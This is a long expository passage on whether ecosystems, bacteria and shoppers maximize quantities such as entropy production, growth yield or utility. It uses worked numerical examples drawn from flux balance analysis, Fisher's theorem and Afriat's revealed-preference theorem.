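Which of two ecosystem states has the higher eco-exergy can depend on the weight given to each group of organisms. Suppose that plants, grazers and omnivores have biomasses of 50, 10 and 2 in state A and 40, 6 and 6 in state B. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, eco-exergy is 80 in A and 82 in B. If the omnivores' weight is 4 instead, eco-exergy is 78 in A and 76 in B. An ecologist would therefore have to fix the weights before comparing the states.

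The ranking by entropy production also depends on the system boundary, as it did for the atmosphere. The 10 extra units of sunlight that the plants absorb in B warm the soil in A. If the system includes the soil, A and B turn the same amount of sunlight into heat.

### Are the goal functions complementary?

*Complementarity of ecological goal functions* (Fath, Patten and Choi, 2001) expresses ten proposed principles in the common notation of network analysis and concludes that they are mutually consistent. The hardest pair to reconcile was maximum dissipation and minimum *specific* dissipation, which is dissipation per unit of biomass. The paper argues that the two are compatible because biomass can grow faster than dissipation. If an ecosystem's dissipation through respiration rises from 100 to 150 units while its biomass rises from 1,000 to 3,000, respiration per unit of biomass falls from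 0.10 to 0.05. The paper reduces the goal functions to three trends: ecosystems capture more energy, retain it longer and recycle more of it.

This is a useful simplification, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence than it first appears. Finn (1976), in *Measures of ecosystem structure and function derived from analysis of flows*, showed that the average number of compartments through which a unit of inflow passes equals the total throughflow divided by the inflow. (Throughflow here counts what enters each compartment, and leaves out the final release of heat.) Storage is throughflow multiplied by the average time spent in a compartment, so

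storage = inflow × path length × residence time

If all three factors rise, throughflow and storage must rise too, just as a rectangle's area, perimeter and diagonal all increase when it gets longer and wider. Ten goal functions built from a few shared factors are therefore not ten independent confirmations of a law, even if they all increase.

Quantities that can rise together don't necessarily reach their maximum in the same state. In the example, throughflow is 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 in state A and 110 + 30 + 40 = 180 in state B, but path length falls from 1.70 to 1.64. Fath partly allows for this by associating different goal functions with different stages of development, starting with energy capture and then biomass growth. An ecologist could test that defence by identifying the stage from other evidence before measuring the goal functions.

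### Entropy production in model food webs

A thin layer of liquid heated from below at first only conducts the heat. Past a certain temperature difference, the liquid begins to circulate in regular cells, which carry more heat and produce more entropy. Eric Schneider and James Kay took these cells as a model for all self-organizing systems, including ecosystems. *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production* (Meysman and Bruers, 2010) turned this analogy into hypotheses precise enough to test in standard food-web equations.

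The models describe deep-sea mud, where dead organic matter arrives from above and organisms convert it to carbon dioxide. A slow chemical reaction also converts it without any organisms. For a fixed food supply, entropy production depends only on the total rate of conversion.

| Food web | Does life raise entropy production? | Does the stable state produce the most? | Does more food always raise it? |
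|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumers and predators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consumers and omnivores | Yes | No | No |

Predators make a difference in the equations because the state with the highest entropy production, which has consumers but no predators, is unstable. With the published parameters and the largest food supply in the simulations, lifeless mud converts about 100 moles of carbon per cubic metre per year, and consumers alone raise this to about 190. There are then 4.5 moles of consumers per cubic metre, and predators need only about 1.7 to maintain their numbers, so a few introduced predators will multiply. They eat the consumers down to 1.7, and conversion settles at about 179.

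With omnivores, even the predicted direction of change can be wrong. When the food supply rises past about 17,400 moles per cubic metre, the omnivores eliminate the consumers they had coexisted with, and conversion drops from about 137 to 124 even though more food is available.

The only hypothesis that held in all three webs was that life raises entropy production above the lifeless level, which isn't a claim about a maximum. Defenders of MEP can reply that it applies to systems with many ways of rearranging themselves, and that these webs have only two or three parts with fixed feeding rates. That would exempt the models, but the defenders would also have to give up Schneider and Kay's claim that every self-organizing system behaves like the heated liquid.

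### Daisyworld

Andrew Watson and James Lovelock invented Daisyworld in 1983 to show how life could regulate a planet's temperature. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while pale daisies reflect it and cool them. Ackland's *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* uses a version in which daisies spread across a grid, their offspring vary slightly in colour, and heat diffuses between neighbouring squares.

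Ackland tested entropy production in two senses, one of them the ordinary thermal sense. If the planet maximized thermal entropy production, a sudden brightening of the sun should leave it below its new maximum, and it should then rise as the planet settled. The simulations showed no sign of this. Ackland notes that the principle of maximum entropy production is somewhat difficult to apply here, because the usual theory assumes fixed flows of energy into the system, whereas the daisies change how much sunlight the planet absorbs.

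The other kind measured the variety of daisy colours, which comes from new births. In the simplest model, the temperature that maximizes births also maximizes the number of daisies, so the two hypotheses make the same prediction. Ackland separated the predictions by making births most frequent at 22.5 °C and deaths least frequent at 32.5 °C. The planet then maximized the amount of life, settling near 32.5 °C with daisies on almost all of its surface.

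In Watson and Lovelock's original model, Ackland found that the stable state was always the one with the least bare ground. Competition for space explains why. If we ignore the daisies' effect on temperature, a type of daisy spreads when xβ is greater than γ, where x is the bare fraction of the ground, β is the type's birth rate on bare ground and γ is its death rate. It stops spreading when x = γ/β. If two types both have γ = 0.3, the one with β = 0.6 stops at 50 per cent bare ground, while the one with β = 0.75 continues until only 40 per cent is bare. At that point the first type's birth rate is 0.24, below its death rate of 0.3, so it dies out.

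Here, competition between individuals does minimize a quantity of the whole system, because all the daisies need the same resource and nothing eats them. In the deep-sea model, consumers alone similarly reduce the uneaten food to about 1,000 moles per cubic metre, but adding predators raises it to more than 2,100.

### A pond with two planning horizons

Joseph Vallino has developed MEP for microbial communities whose conditions keep changing. Vallino and Tsakalakis (2020), in *Phytoplankton Temporal Strategies Increase Entropy Production in a Marine Food Web Model*, propose that nonliving processes such as fire maximize entropy production at each instant, while living systems maximize the total over a longer period. The length of the period matters because food used for growth can't be burned immediately. Suppose that some microbes burn all their food at a rate of 1 unit an hour and never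 grow. Others burn half as much at first and use the rest to double their numbers every two hours. After one hour, the growing microbes have burned only 0.6 units and the others 1, but after ten hours the growing microbes have burned about 45 units and the others 10.

Vallino and Huber (2018), in *Using Maximum Entropy Production to Describe Microbial Biogeochemistry Over Time and Space*, applied this idea to Siders Pond in Massachusetts. They sampled eight depths over 24 hours and built a model with eight groups of organisms and 28 reactions. They then computed how much each group should invest in each reaction to maximize entropy production over successive periods of either six hours or three days. This avoided fitting about 89 parameters that a conventional model would need.

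Over six simulated days, the short-horizon simulation produced 21.3 gigajoules per kelvin of entropy and the long-horizon one produced 36.5, compared with 12.4 for a sterile pond. Algae hardly grew in the short-horizon simulation but bloomed near the surface in the long-horizon one, as they do in the real pond. The long-horizon simulation fitted six of nine kinds of measurement better than the short-horizon one, but it still had large errors. For example, its hydrogen sulphide concentration peaked at 2,100 millimoles per cubic metre, whereas the real pond's reached 7,000.

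A score of six out of nine is weak evidence, since a fair coin would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. More importantly, the comparison was between two versions of MEP. A model that maximized growth or biomass with the same reactions might have fitted equally well, so the results provide little evidence on whether entropy production is the right objective.

The boundary problem also arose again in the pond. Deep water absorbs all the sunlight whether or not anything lives in it, so many different communities give the same total entropy production. Vallino and Huber therefore maximized it separately at each depth. They had intended to compare this with maximization over the whole pond, but that gave biologically irrelevant results. The physical reason for maximizing at each depth is sensible, but they chose that boundary after seeing the alternative fail.

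*Microbial Communities Are Well Adapted to Disturbances in Energy Input* (Fernandez-Gonzalez, Huber and Vallino, 2016) reports an experiment that bears more directly on the time horizon. Methane-eating microbes were kept in laboratory vessels for 510 days. All the vessels first received methane at a constant rate, then some were switched to 20-day cycles while the others stayed constant. The communities coped well with the cycles, even though bacteria turn over in hours. This is consistent with a long horizon, but the results also suggest a simpler explanation, that rare species multiply when conditions begin to suit them. To support a maximum, an experiment would also need to estimate how much entropy other possible communities would have produced.

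### Why would a whole ecosystem maximize anything?

Natural selection requires things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, as bacteria and trees do. A forest doesn't normally produce daughter forests that inherit its total energy flow and displace forests with smaller flows. Selection among the organisms in a forest can favour a trait that lowers the total, since the trait only has to benefit the organisms that have it. The predators in the deep-sea model multiply because they find enough prey, and the fall in conversion from 190 to 179 doesn't stop them.

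Lotka's argument from competition doesn't close this gap. An organism that captures more energy may well leave more offspring, but it may do so by taking energy from others. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gains the light they lose, but it has to use energy to grow a taller trunk, so the forest as a whole may have less for anything else. Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Thermodynamics in Ecology*, similarly complain that a well-known list of 24 trends in succession, by Howard Odum's brother Eugene, describes what happens without addressing the cause. Chapman and colleagues, who think maximum power and MEP have great potential, acknowledge that neither has a widely accepted derivation.

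Vallino and Huber propose a mechanism that doesn't require ecosystems to reproduce. If food is available and nothing eats it, some organism will eventually arrive or evolve to eat it, provided that this is biologically possible. Food here includes other organisms. This is a plausible account of how unused sources of energy get exploited, and it explains why life raised entropy production in every web that Meysman and Bruers tested. But predators arrive by the same mechanism, and their arrival lowered total entropy production. The argument therefore supports a tendency to exploit each available source, which doesn't always maximize the total.

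Others look for the mechanism in physics. Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life*, argue that molecules able to copy themselves increase entropy production exponentially, and that later evolution continues this trend. Annila and Baverstock (2026), in *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, go further and treat natural selection as one case of energy flows selecting whatever restores balance in the least time. They cite patterns that recur in living and non-living systems, such as skewed, nearly lognormal distributions. However, multiplying many random factors also gives a lognormal distribution, whether or not anything is at a maximum. And the exponential growth that Sawada and colleagues describe doesn't show that the final state produces more entropy than every alternative.

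Ecological theory can also use energy without a goal function. In *An energetic unification of ecological theory*, Saavedra starts from a balance in which the energy entering a community must be enough to maintain its biomass and make up for the energy lost in passing between species. Communities that take in less than this don't persist, but many different communities could satisfy the balance. Saavedra explicitly doesn't claim that one quantity governs all ecological models.

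### Limits to the biosphere

Kleidon, whose work on the atmosphere's maximum power appeared earlier, has proposed that life evolves towards thermodynamic limits and then pushes those limits higher. The most obvious comparison, between photosynthesis and its theoretical limit, counts against this proposal. According to *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, Life and Earth's Planetary Machinery Revisited* (Kleidon, 2024), photosynthesis could in principle store about 18 per cent of the energy in sunlight, but natural ecosystems typically store less than 3 per cent.

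Kleidon attributes this shortfall to a constraint that the limit on converting light leaves out. Leaves take in carbon dioxide through pores that also let water vapour out, in a fairly fixed ratio. Gas exchange is therefore limited by how fast the air can carry the vapour away, which Kleidon calculates from the maximum power of rising air. On this account, land plants are close to the limit on gas exchange even though they are far from the limit on converting light. Photosynthetic efficiency correlates closely with evaporation across the continents, but this is better evidence for the constraint than for a maximum, because the link between water loss and carbon uptake would produce the correlation even if plants were well below the limit. Kleidon's stronger evidence is that his calculated evaporation agrees with observations where soil water is plentiful.

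Plants can also change the limit. Deep roots reach water that lasts through dry periods, which raises evaporation and productivity by roughly 10 per cent. To test whether vegetation maximizes productivity, a modeller must therefore decide beforehand whether root depth is a constraint or something plants can adjust.

*An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025) makes a more modest use of thermodynamics. It derives a ceiling on productivity, as a share of what the available power could otherwise support, of

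(1 − x₀)/(1 + q)

where x₀ is the share of power that goes to baseline costs and q is the added cost for each unit of production. If x₀ is 0.4 and q is 0.5, the ceiling is 40 per cent. An observed productivity of 60 per cent would show that the assumed costs or the estimate of available power were wrong. Productivities of 10 and 39 per cent are both compatible with the ceiling, which makes no claim that a biosphere will approach it.

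## Bacteria and fast growth: what natural selection maximizes

Unlike a forest, a bacterium divides into two bacteria that inherit its genes. If one cell divides faster than its neighbours, its descendants become a larger share of the population. The claim that bacteria maximize growth therefore has the mechanism that the ecosystem goal functions lacked. Microbiologists also know enough about a bacterium's chemistry to calculate how well it could grow.

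### Growth as a linear program

The calculation is called flux balance analysis, and a *flux* is the rate at which a reaction runs. Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, write its constraints as

S·v = 0, with a lower and an upper limit on each flux vᵢ

Here v is the list of all the fluxes, and each row of the table S shows how much of one substance each reaction makes or uses up. The equation means that the cell makes each internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it. Many sets of fluxes satisfy these constraints, and the modeller usually picks the one that gives the most growth. Since the constraints and the objective are linear, this is a *linear program*, which a computer can solve even for a thousand reactions.

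Take an invented cell with two reactions. Respiration, v₁, turns one unit of glucose and two units of oxygen into 5 units of growth. Fermentation, v₂, turns one unit of glucose into only 2 units of growth and leaves a unit of acetate as waste, but needs no oxygen. The cell can take up at most 10 units of glucose and 12 of oxygen an hour. The problem is to

maximize 5v₁ + 2v₂, subject to v₁ + v₂ ≤ 10, 2v₁ ≤ 12, v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0

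A linear program always has a solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, and this region has four corners.

| Respiration | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermentation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Growth | 0 | 30 | 20 | 38 |

The analysis predicts that the cell respires 6 units of glucose, ferments 4 and releases 4 units of acetate. With unlimited oxygen it would respire all 10, grow by 50 and release no acetate.

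Maximizing growth may not determine everything that happens inside the cell. If the invented cell had two equally good routes for respiration, it could split the 6 units between them in any way and still grow by 38. In the *E. coli* model that Schuetz and colleagues built, maximizing growth left four of ten key flux ratios undetermined.

The model also leaves out time. Schuetz and colleagues note that "maximizing the growth rate" in flux balance analysis means maximizing the *yield*, the amount of new cell material from a given amount of food. A cell with a lower yield can still grow faster if it takes up food faster.

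### Evolving towards the prediction

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, tested the calculation with a model they had built beforehand and did not fit to the new data. When *E. coli* grew on malate, its metabolism matched the predicted optimum from the start. On glycerol it grew well below the optimum. The strain had presumably never had to compete on glycerol alone, so evolution might not yet have raised its growth there to the optimum.

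They therefore let it continue, growing the bacteria on glycerol at 30 °C and repeatedly moving samples to fresh food while the cells were still growing at full speed. In 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which cut the doubling time from three hours to about 75 minutes. The cells' metabolism moved to the predicted optimum. A second culture reached nearly the same state by a somewhat different route. Neither culture changed further over another 300 generations. A third, with a different starting point and a temperature of 37 °C, grew about 30 per cent faster by the end and also finished where the model predicted.

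This is good evidence of a tendency, because Ibarra and colleagues fixed the objective in advance and several cultures converged on it. The mechanism is also clear, since a mutant that grows at 0.55 per hour among cells that grow at 0.23 increases about 25-fold relative to them in ten hours. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* describes the mutations responsible in experiments of this kind, which recur in the gene for an enzyme that processes glycerol and in genes that affect the regulation of many other genes. They raise relative fitness in jumps of roughly 30 to 80 per cent.

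It is less clear that growth itself reached a maximum. The model calculates the fastest growth possible for a given uptake of food and oxygen, but evolution can change the uptake. Cells grown on malate were already at the predicted optimum, yet after 500 generations they grew 19 per cent faster because they took up more malate and oxygen. On glucose, growth rose by 17 per cent while the cells continued to waste some of their food as acetate, so selection favoured speed even where this meant a lower yield.

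Growth on glycerol also plateaued below the maximum possible rate. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* reports that strains evolved on glycerol reached growth rates of about 0.64 per hour, while strains that evolved with a mutation-causing chemical reached 0.74. A population can stop improving because useful mutations have become rare, long before it runs out of possible improvements.

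### Eleven objectives inside the cell

Several objectives can predict the same growth, so Schuetz and colleagues compared predictions of the fluxes inside *E. coli*. Experimenters can measure these fluxes by feeding cells a heavier form of carbon and tracing where it goes. Schuetz and colleagues tested 11 objectives, each alone or with one of eight sets of extra constraints, under six conditions, and found that no single objective fitted all six.

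| Condition | Objectives that fitted best without extra constraints |
|---|---|
| Plenty of glucose, with oxygen or nitrate for respiration | ATP per unit of flux |
| Scarce glucose or scarce ammonium | ATP yield or growth yield |
| Plenty of glucose, but no oxygen or nitrate | All the main candidates did about equally well |

ATP is the molecule that supplies energy to most of a cell's reactions. ATP per unit of flux is the rate of ATP production divided by the sum of the squares of all the fluxes. Maximizing this ratio favours short pathways, which need fewer enzymes, over long ones that extract more energy.

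The objectives differed mainly in how well they predicted acetate release. With plenty of glucose and oxygen, the cells sent 58 per cent of the relevant intermediate to acetate, although respiring it would have yielded more energy. Only maximizing ATP per unit of flux predicted this without extra constraints. But when food was scarce, the cells released little or no acetate, and the same objective was useless unless constraints were added. Testing cells without oxygen or nitrate has almost no power to distinguish between objectives, because their chemistry leaves them few alternatives.

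Maximizing growth yield also predicts acetate production, but only if the modeller sets the limit on oxygen uptake between 5 and 7 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, under a common assumption about how much ATP respiration makes. Measured limits are about 11.5 to 15. Lowering the limit to get the right prediction is no better than adding a constraint to make maximum entropy production fit. However, the rival objectives that didn't include growth had an advantage, because Schuetz and colleagues set the growth rate to its measured value when testing them.

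A more realistic constraint might legitimately save the claim that the cell maximizes growth. Suppose that the invented cell has unlimited glucose and oxygen but a limited amount of protein for enzymes, and that respiration needs three times as much protein as fermentation for each unit of glucose. Respiration then gives 5/3 units of growth for each unit of protein, and fermentation gives 2, so the cell grows fastest by fermenting all its glucose. Its objective is still growth, but it behaves as though it were conserving enzymes.

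Other researchers have worked backwards from fluxes to objectives. *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* describes a method of searching for a weighted combination of fluxes whose maximization would explain the data. Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, and Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, developed further methods for metabolism. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) applies the same reasoning to biological systems more widely.

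The two-reaction cell shows why the answer may not be identifiable. Respiring 6 units and fermenting 4 is the best choice for weights of 5 and 2, but also for 5 and 4, or for any positive weights that favour respiration. Giving the cell more oxygen doesn't help, because all these objectives predict the same change. Limiting its protein does help. With weights of 5 and 2 the cell would only ferment, and with 5 and 1 it would only respire. (The same difficulty is worse for people, who also make mistakes.)

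### Three objectives at once

Perhaps cells compromise between objectives. A state is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Suppose the invented cell, with its original limits, benefits from more growth and from less total flux. Respiring 6 units and fermenting none gives a growth of 30 with a flux of 6, which is Pareto optimal. Fermenting 10 units gives a growth of 20 with a flux of 10, which is worse on both objectives and so is not Pareto optimal. But doing nothing is also Pareto optimal, since no other state has so little flux. Saying that a state is Pareto optimal is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it maximizes growth.

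*Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (Schuetz et al., 2012) compared 54 objectives with 44 sets of measured *E. coli* fluxes. No two objectives together described all the measurements adequately, but three did: high ATP yield, high growth yield and low total flux. On axes scaled from 0 to 1, every measured state was within 0.025 of the Pareto surface, the set of best possible compromises. By comparison, 10,000 random sets of feasible fluxes were on average much further from this surface, even excluding those that wasted energy in loops or produced very little growth.

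Schuetz et al. chose the three objectives because they fit these data, so new data are a better test. Fluxes from eight other species of bacteria also lay close to the surface. In one species, mutants with badly disturbed metabolism had fluxes further below it.

The *E. coli* cells were close to the surface but not on it. A little below the surface, most fluxes can vary a great deal without making the score any worse. The flux through one enzyme, for example, could be anywhere from 3 to 11 millimoles per gram per hour with the same score. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports this kind of freedom in a wide range of biological systems. Yet the fluxes in the *E. coli* strains clustered around particular values, so something else must restrict them.

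Schuetz et al. propose that cells stay short of the optimum because this lets them switch to other foods with smaller changes in flux. According to their calculations, switching does take smaller changes from the cells' actual states than from the nearest optimum. They also examined a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. It had split into cells that grew slowly on glucose but switched quickly to acetate, and cells that grew fast but switched slowly. As predicted, the fast switchers needed smaller changes in flux than their ancestor. The slow switchers, which the hypothesis did not cover, needed larger ones. The explanation therefore passed a test that could have refuted it, but only for one of the two types. Because the same selection regime produced two different solutions, it is also hard to name a single quantity that the population maximizes.

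### A statistical test for partial optimization

"Close to the surface" is still a loose measure. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, offer a more exact one. Let θ be a system's adjustable parameters and U(θ) its score on the proposed objective. They assume that nature draws the parameters with probability

P(θ) ∝ exp(βU(θ))

If β is 0, every setting is equally likely and the system isn't optimized. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best settings. Intermediate values describe partial optimization. The plant from the start of the report has seven leaf positions, and number 6 is the best. If β were 0.3, its leaves would be in position 6 about 43 per cent of the time and in the worst position about 4 per cent.

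The test compares how well the data fit β = 0 with how well they fit the best positive value. Simulations of unoptimized systems show how much better the positive value can fit by chance. In the plant example, a single plant with its leaves in the best position is weak evidence, because a random plant would be there one time in seven. The chance that two unrelated random plants would both be there is one in 49, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

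A second calculation estimates how strongly the system is optimized, on a scale from 0 for the average random setting to 1 for the maximum. The plant in position 2 scored 15 per cent on this scale. The results of the two calculations can differ, because with enough data even a trivial degree of optimization becomes statistically significant.

Młynarski and colleagues tried the method on a simulated nerve cell with two parameters, whose objective was to convey whether a predator, a prey animal or a mate was present. They tested 20 responses from each of three cells. Only the best-tuned cell passed, although the data from another also favoured some optimization. They then simulated populations of 64 cells. For a population generated with β = 12, the method estimated β as 12.8. Even with optimization this strong, about 30 per cent of the possible parameter settings remained open to the cells.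 In another population, the cells were all very similar but their settings conveyed little information, and the method estimated β as 0, so uniformity alone doesn't count as optimization.

The method can also estimate an unknown parameter, such as the energy a nerve cell uses for each pulse, together with β. This helps to distinguish a missing constraint from a weak optimizer, provided that all the cells share one value of the parameter. If each cell had its own value, the objective could be adjusted to fit every cell.

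Its weakest point is the meaning of "random". Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the result can depend on which parameters describe the system and how widely they may range. For example, if lens widths are spread evenly between 1 and 3 units, lens areas are not spread evenly between the corresponding limits, so a biologist who picks widths at random will get a different distribution of eyes from one who picks areas at random.

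Biophysicists have applied a similar idea to bacteria. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) describes a model by De Martino and colleagues in which a population's fluxes are as random as its average growth rate allows. Faster growth requires less random fluxes. The model also predicts that the spread of growth rates among cells increases linearly with the growth rate, so experimenters can test what it says about the shortfall from maximum growth.

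### Selection can lower average fitness

Natural selection can improve a population, as in the glycerol experiment, but a simple game shows that it doesn't always do so. Individuals meet in random pairs, and the number of offspring each has depends on what both do. Two cooperators have 3 each and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave like their parents.

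If the share of cooperators is x, a cooperator averages 3x and a defector averages 1 + 4x, which is always more. The population's average is 1 + 3x − x².

| Share of cooperators | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's average | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Defector's average | – | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Population's average | 3 | 2.89 | 2.25 | 1.29 | 1 |

Once a few defectors appear, they spread until nobody cooperates. Average fitness falls from 3 to 1, even though selection favours the fitter type at every step.

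This is consistent with Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", on the reading that George Price worked out in 1972. People often summarize the theorem as saying that selection always increases average fitness. On Price's reading, it covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in how common each gene is, with the effects of the genes held fixed. This part equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variation that parents reliably pass on, so it can't be negative. The theorem doesn't limit the other part, which comes from changes in the environment, including the behaviour of other members of the population.

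The game shows both parts when its payoffs are treated as growth rates. If half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, so the variance is 0.75², or about 0.56. If those payoffs stayed fixed, the spread of defectors would raise the average at a rate of 0.56. But each lost cooperator also lowers everyone else's payoff, which lowers the average at a rate of 1.31. The average therefore falls at a rate of 0.75, yet Fisher's theorem holds exactly because it covers only the first part, which equals the variance.

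In the glycerol experiment, the cells always had plenty of food, so a fast-growing mutant hardly affected its neighbours' growth. Under those conditions, selection raises the average growth rate. If the cells had to share a limited supply, a fast but wasteful mutant could spread by using up food that others would have turned into more growth.

### Do organisms maximize fitness?

The biologist Alan Grafen has defended the claim that each organism does as well as it can given what the others do, which doesn't require the population's average to rise. In a population of defectors, each individual maximizes its own payoff, since a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1, but the average payoff is the lowest possible. Grafen's mathematical results connect this kind of optimization with genetics. If every organism already has the best trait available to it, selection changes nothing and no available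 mutant can spread.

Critics reply that this describes an endpoint but doesn't show that populations reach it. Genetics can prevent this, for example when the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene. The glycerol bacteria avoid this problem because a dividing cell copies nearly all of its genes.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin doubted that biologists can tell which traits selection favoured. In a paper that Bialek discusses, they pointed to the decorated triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces are there because a dome on round arches needs them, but the pictures fit so well that the spaces might seem to exist to display them. Bialek accepts this as a caution, but replies that asking which problem is hard would have identified the right purpose, because far fewer shapes would hold up the dome than would display the pictures.

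Organisms can also have parts with conflicting interests. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes fruit flies in which genes on the male's X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y. The surviving sperm carry the X, so the genes spread even though the male is left with far fewer sperm. Grafen wrote of an organism's traits as its instrument "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity it maximizes. Okasha argues that such language presupposes a *unity of purpose*, meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they serve one overall end. Most organisms come close to this because they have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict.

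### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha considers whether statements about goals in biology describe objective facts, reflect a human bias towards seeing purposes, or are useful heuristics even when they aren't literally true. The answer depends on what the particular statement is about.

Biologists and philosophers once debated whether processes such as a tadpole's development have goals. Ernest Nagel's two main marks of a goal-directed process are also the marks of a tendency, and even a marble in a bowl has them. Nagel added a condition to exclude the marble, but Okasha thinks that no definition based on behaviour alone has both excluded it and singled out one goal for each process. He thinks goal-directedness is an objective property only if these processes share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the end state that helps to bring that state about; otherwise, people are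 projecting goals onto them.

In some freshwater plankton, the quantity the organism represents can differ from the one selection favoured. These plankton move up and down each day, keeping the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can confirm with lamps. But selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit that correlates with the light level, such as avoiding predators. If an experimenter moved only the lamp, the plankton would follow it, even into danger.

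With animal behaviour, the question is whether an animal acts on something like a belief and a desire. In one test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting from habit. Okasha thinks some animals probably do have goals in this sense, but that observers sometimes see goals where there are none. For example, *Portia* spiders seem to plan the long detours they take to reach their prey, but experiments show that they steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

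Evolutionary biologists also say that a worker bee eats other workers' eggs because it "wants" the queen's offspring to survive. They don't mean this literally, and Okasha considers it a useful heuristic as long as the bee's traits serve a single end. Saying that *E. coli* on glycerol "tries" to grow faster is useful in the same way. The experiment selected for fast growth, but nothing in it suggests that a cell represents its growth rate.

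The heuristic misleads when an organism lacks unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The rest of the ant's behaviour still helps it survive. A biologist who assumed the ant maximizes its own fitness would find the climb inexplicable or invent a hidden benefit to the ant. Including the fluke in the system explains the climb, because the fluke must get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle.

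## A shopper on a budget: measuring how nearly choices maximize

Microbiologists tested *E. coli* against named objectives such as growth. Economists usually can't name a shopper's objective, because people want different things, but they can test whether a person's choices fit any single objective. Samuelson, who had complained that utility theory was close to a tautology, proposed such a test in 1938 that needs only a record of prices and purchases.

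Suppose a shopper makes two trips to buy rice and beans, with 10 to spend each time. The basket (2, 4) contains 2 kilograms of rice and 4 of beans.

| | First trip | Second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Price of rice | 1 | 2 |
| Price of beans | 2 | 1 |
| Basket bought | (2, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Cost of that basket | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the other trip's basket | 8 | 8 |

Basket A is *revealed preferred* to basket B if the shopper bought A when B was affordable. On the first trip the shopper bought (2, 4), although (4, 2) would have cost 8 and left 2 for more food. If more food is better, (2, 4) must be strictly better than (4, 2). By the same reasoning, the second trip implies the reverse. No utility function can give each basket a higher number than the other, so these purchases don't maximize any.

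### Afriat's theorem

Contradictions can also involve more than two baskets, as when a shopper's choices reveal a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Samuelson's condition covered only pairs, and Houthakker extended it to longer chains in 1950. The version in use today, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one rejected basket was cheaper than the basket bought instead.

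In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is exactly the right one. As Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, state the theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that the shopper likes mixtures at least as much as extremes.) Both are also equivalent to a set of inequalities. Each trip t must have a utility Uₜ for the basket bought and a positive number λₜ, the value of a little extra money on that trip, such that for every other trip s

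Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at trip t's prices)

For the shopper above, the two inequalities are U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

A second shopper faces the same prices but buys (4, 3) on the first trip and (3, 4) on the second. Each basket costs 10, and the other would have cost 11. Now the right-hand sides are λ₁ and λ₂, so setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. These numbers also provide a utility function. For x kilograms of rice and y of beans, it is the smaller of

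x + 2y − 10 and 2x + y − 10

No basket that was affordable on either trip scores above 0, and both of the shopper's baskets score exactly 0.

The claim that a shopper maximizes utility can therefore fail, unlike the claim about the stone. A function that gives every basket the value 7 would also fit the first shopper's purchases, and so would a different function for each trip. Afriat's theorem rules out both by requiring that more is better and that one function fit every purchase. Requiring the function to be concave adds nothing testable, because if any function that meets these two requirements fits the data, a concave one does too.

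The claim becomes empty again if the records leave out a good. Suppose the first shopper also bought 3 kilograms of onions on the second trip, and onions cost 1 per kilogram on both trips. The second basket would have cost 11 on the first trip, more than the shopper spent then, so the contradiction would disappear. Crawford and De Rock report Hal Varian's general result that when all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing, no list of purchases can fail the test.

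### The efficiency index

The axiom gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly someone fails. It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts A as revealed preferred to B only if B cost no more than e times what the shopper spent on A. Lowering e removes comparisons. Afriat's *efficiency index* is the level to which e must fall to remove the last contradiction. For the first shopper, the rejected basket cost 80 per cent of the budget on both trips. The comparisons disappear once e is below 0.8, so the index is 0.8.

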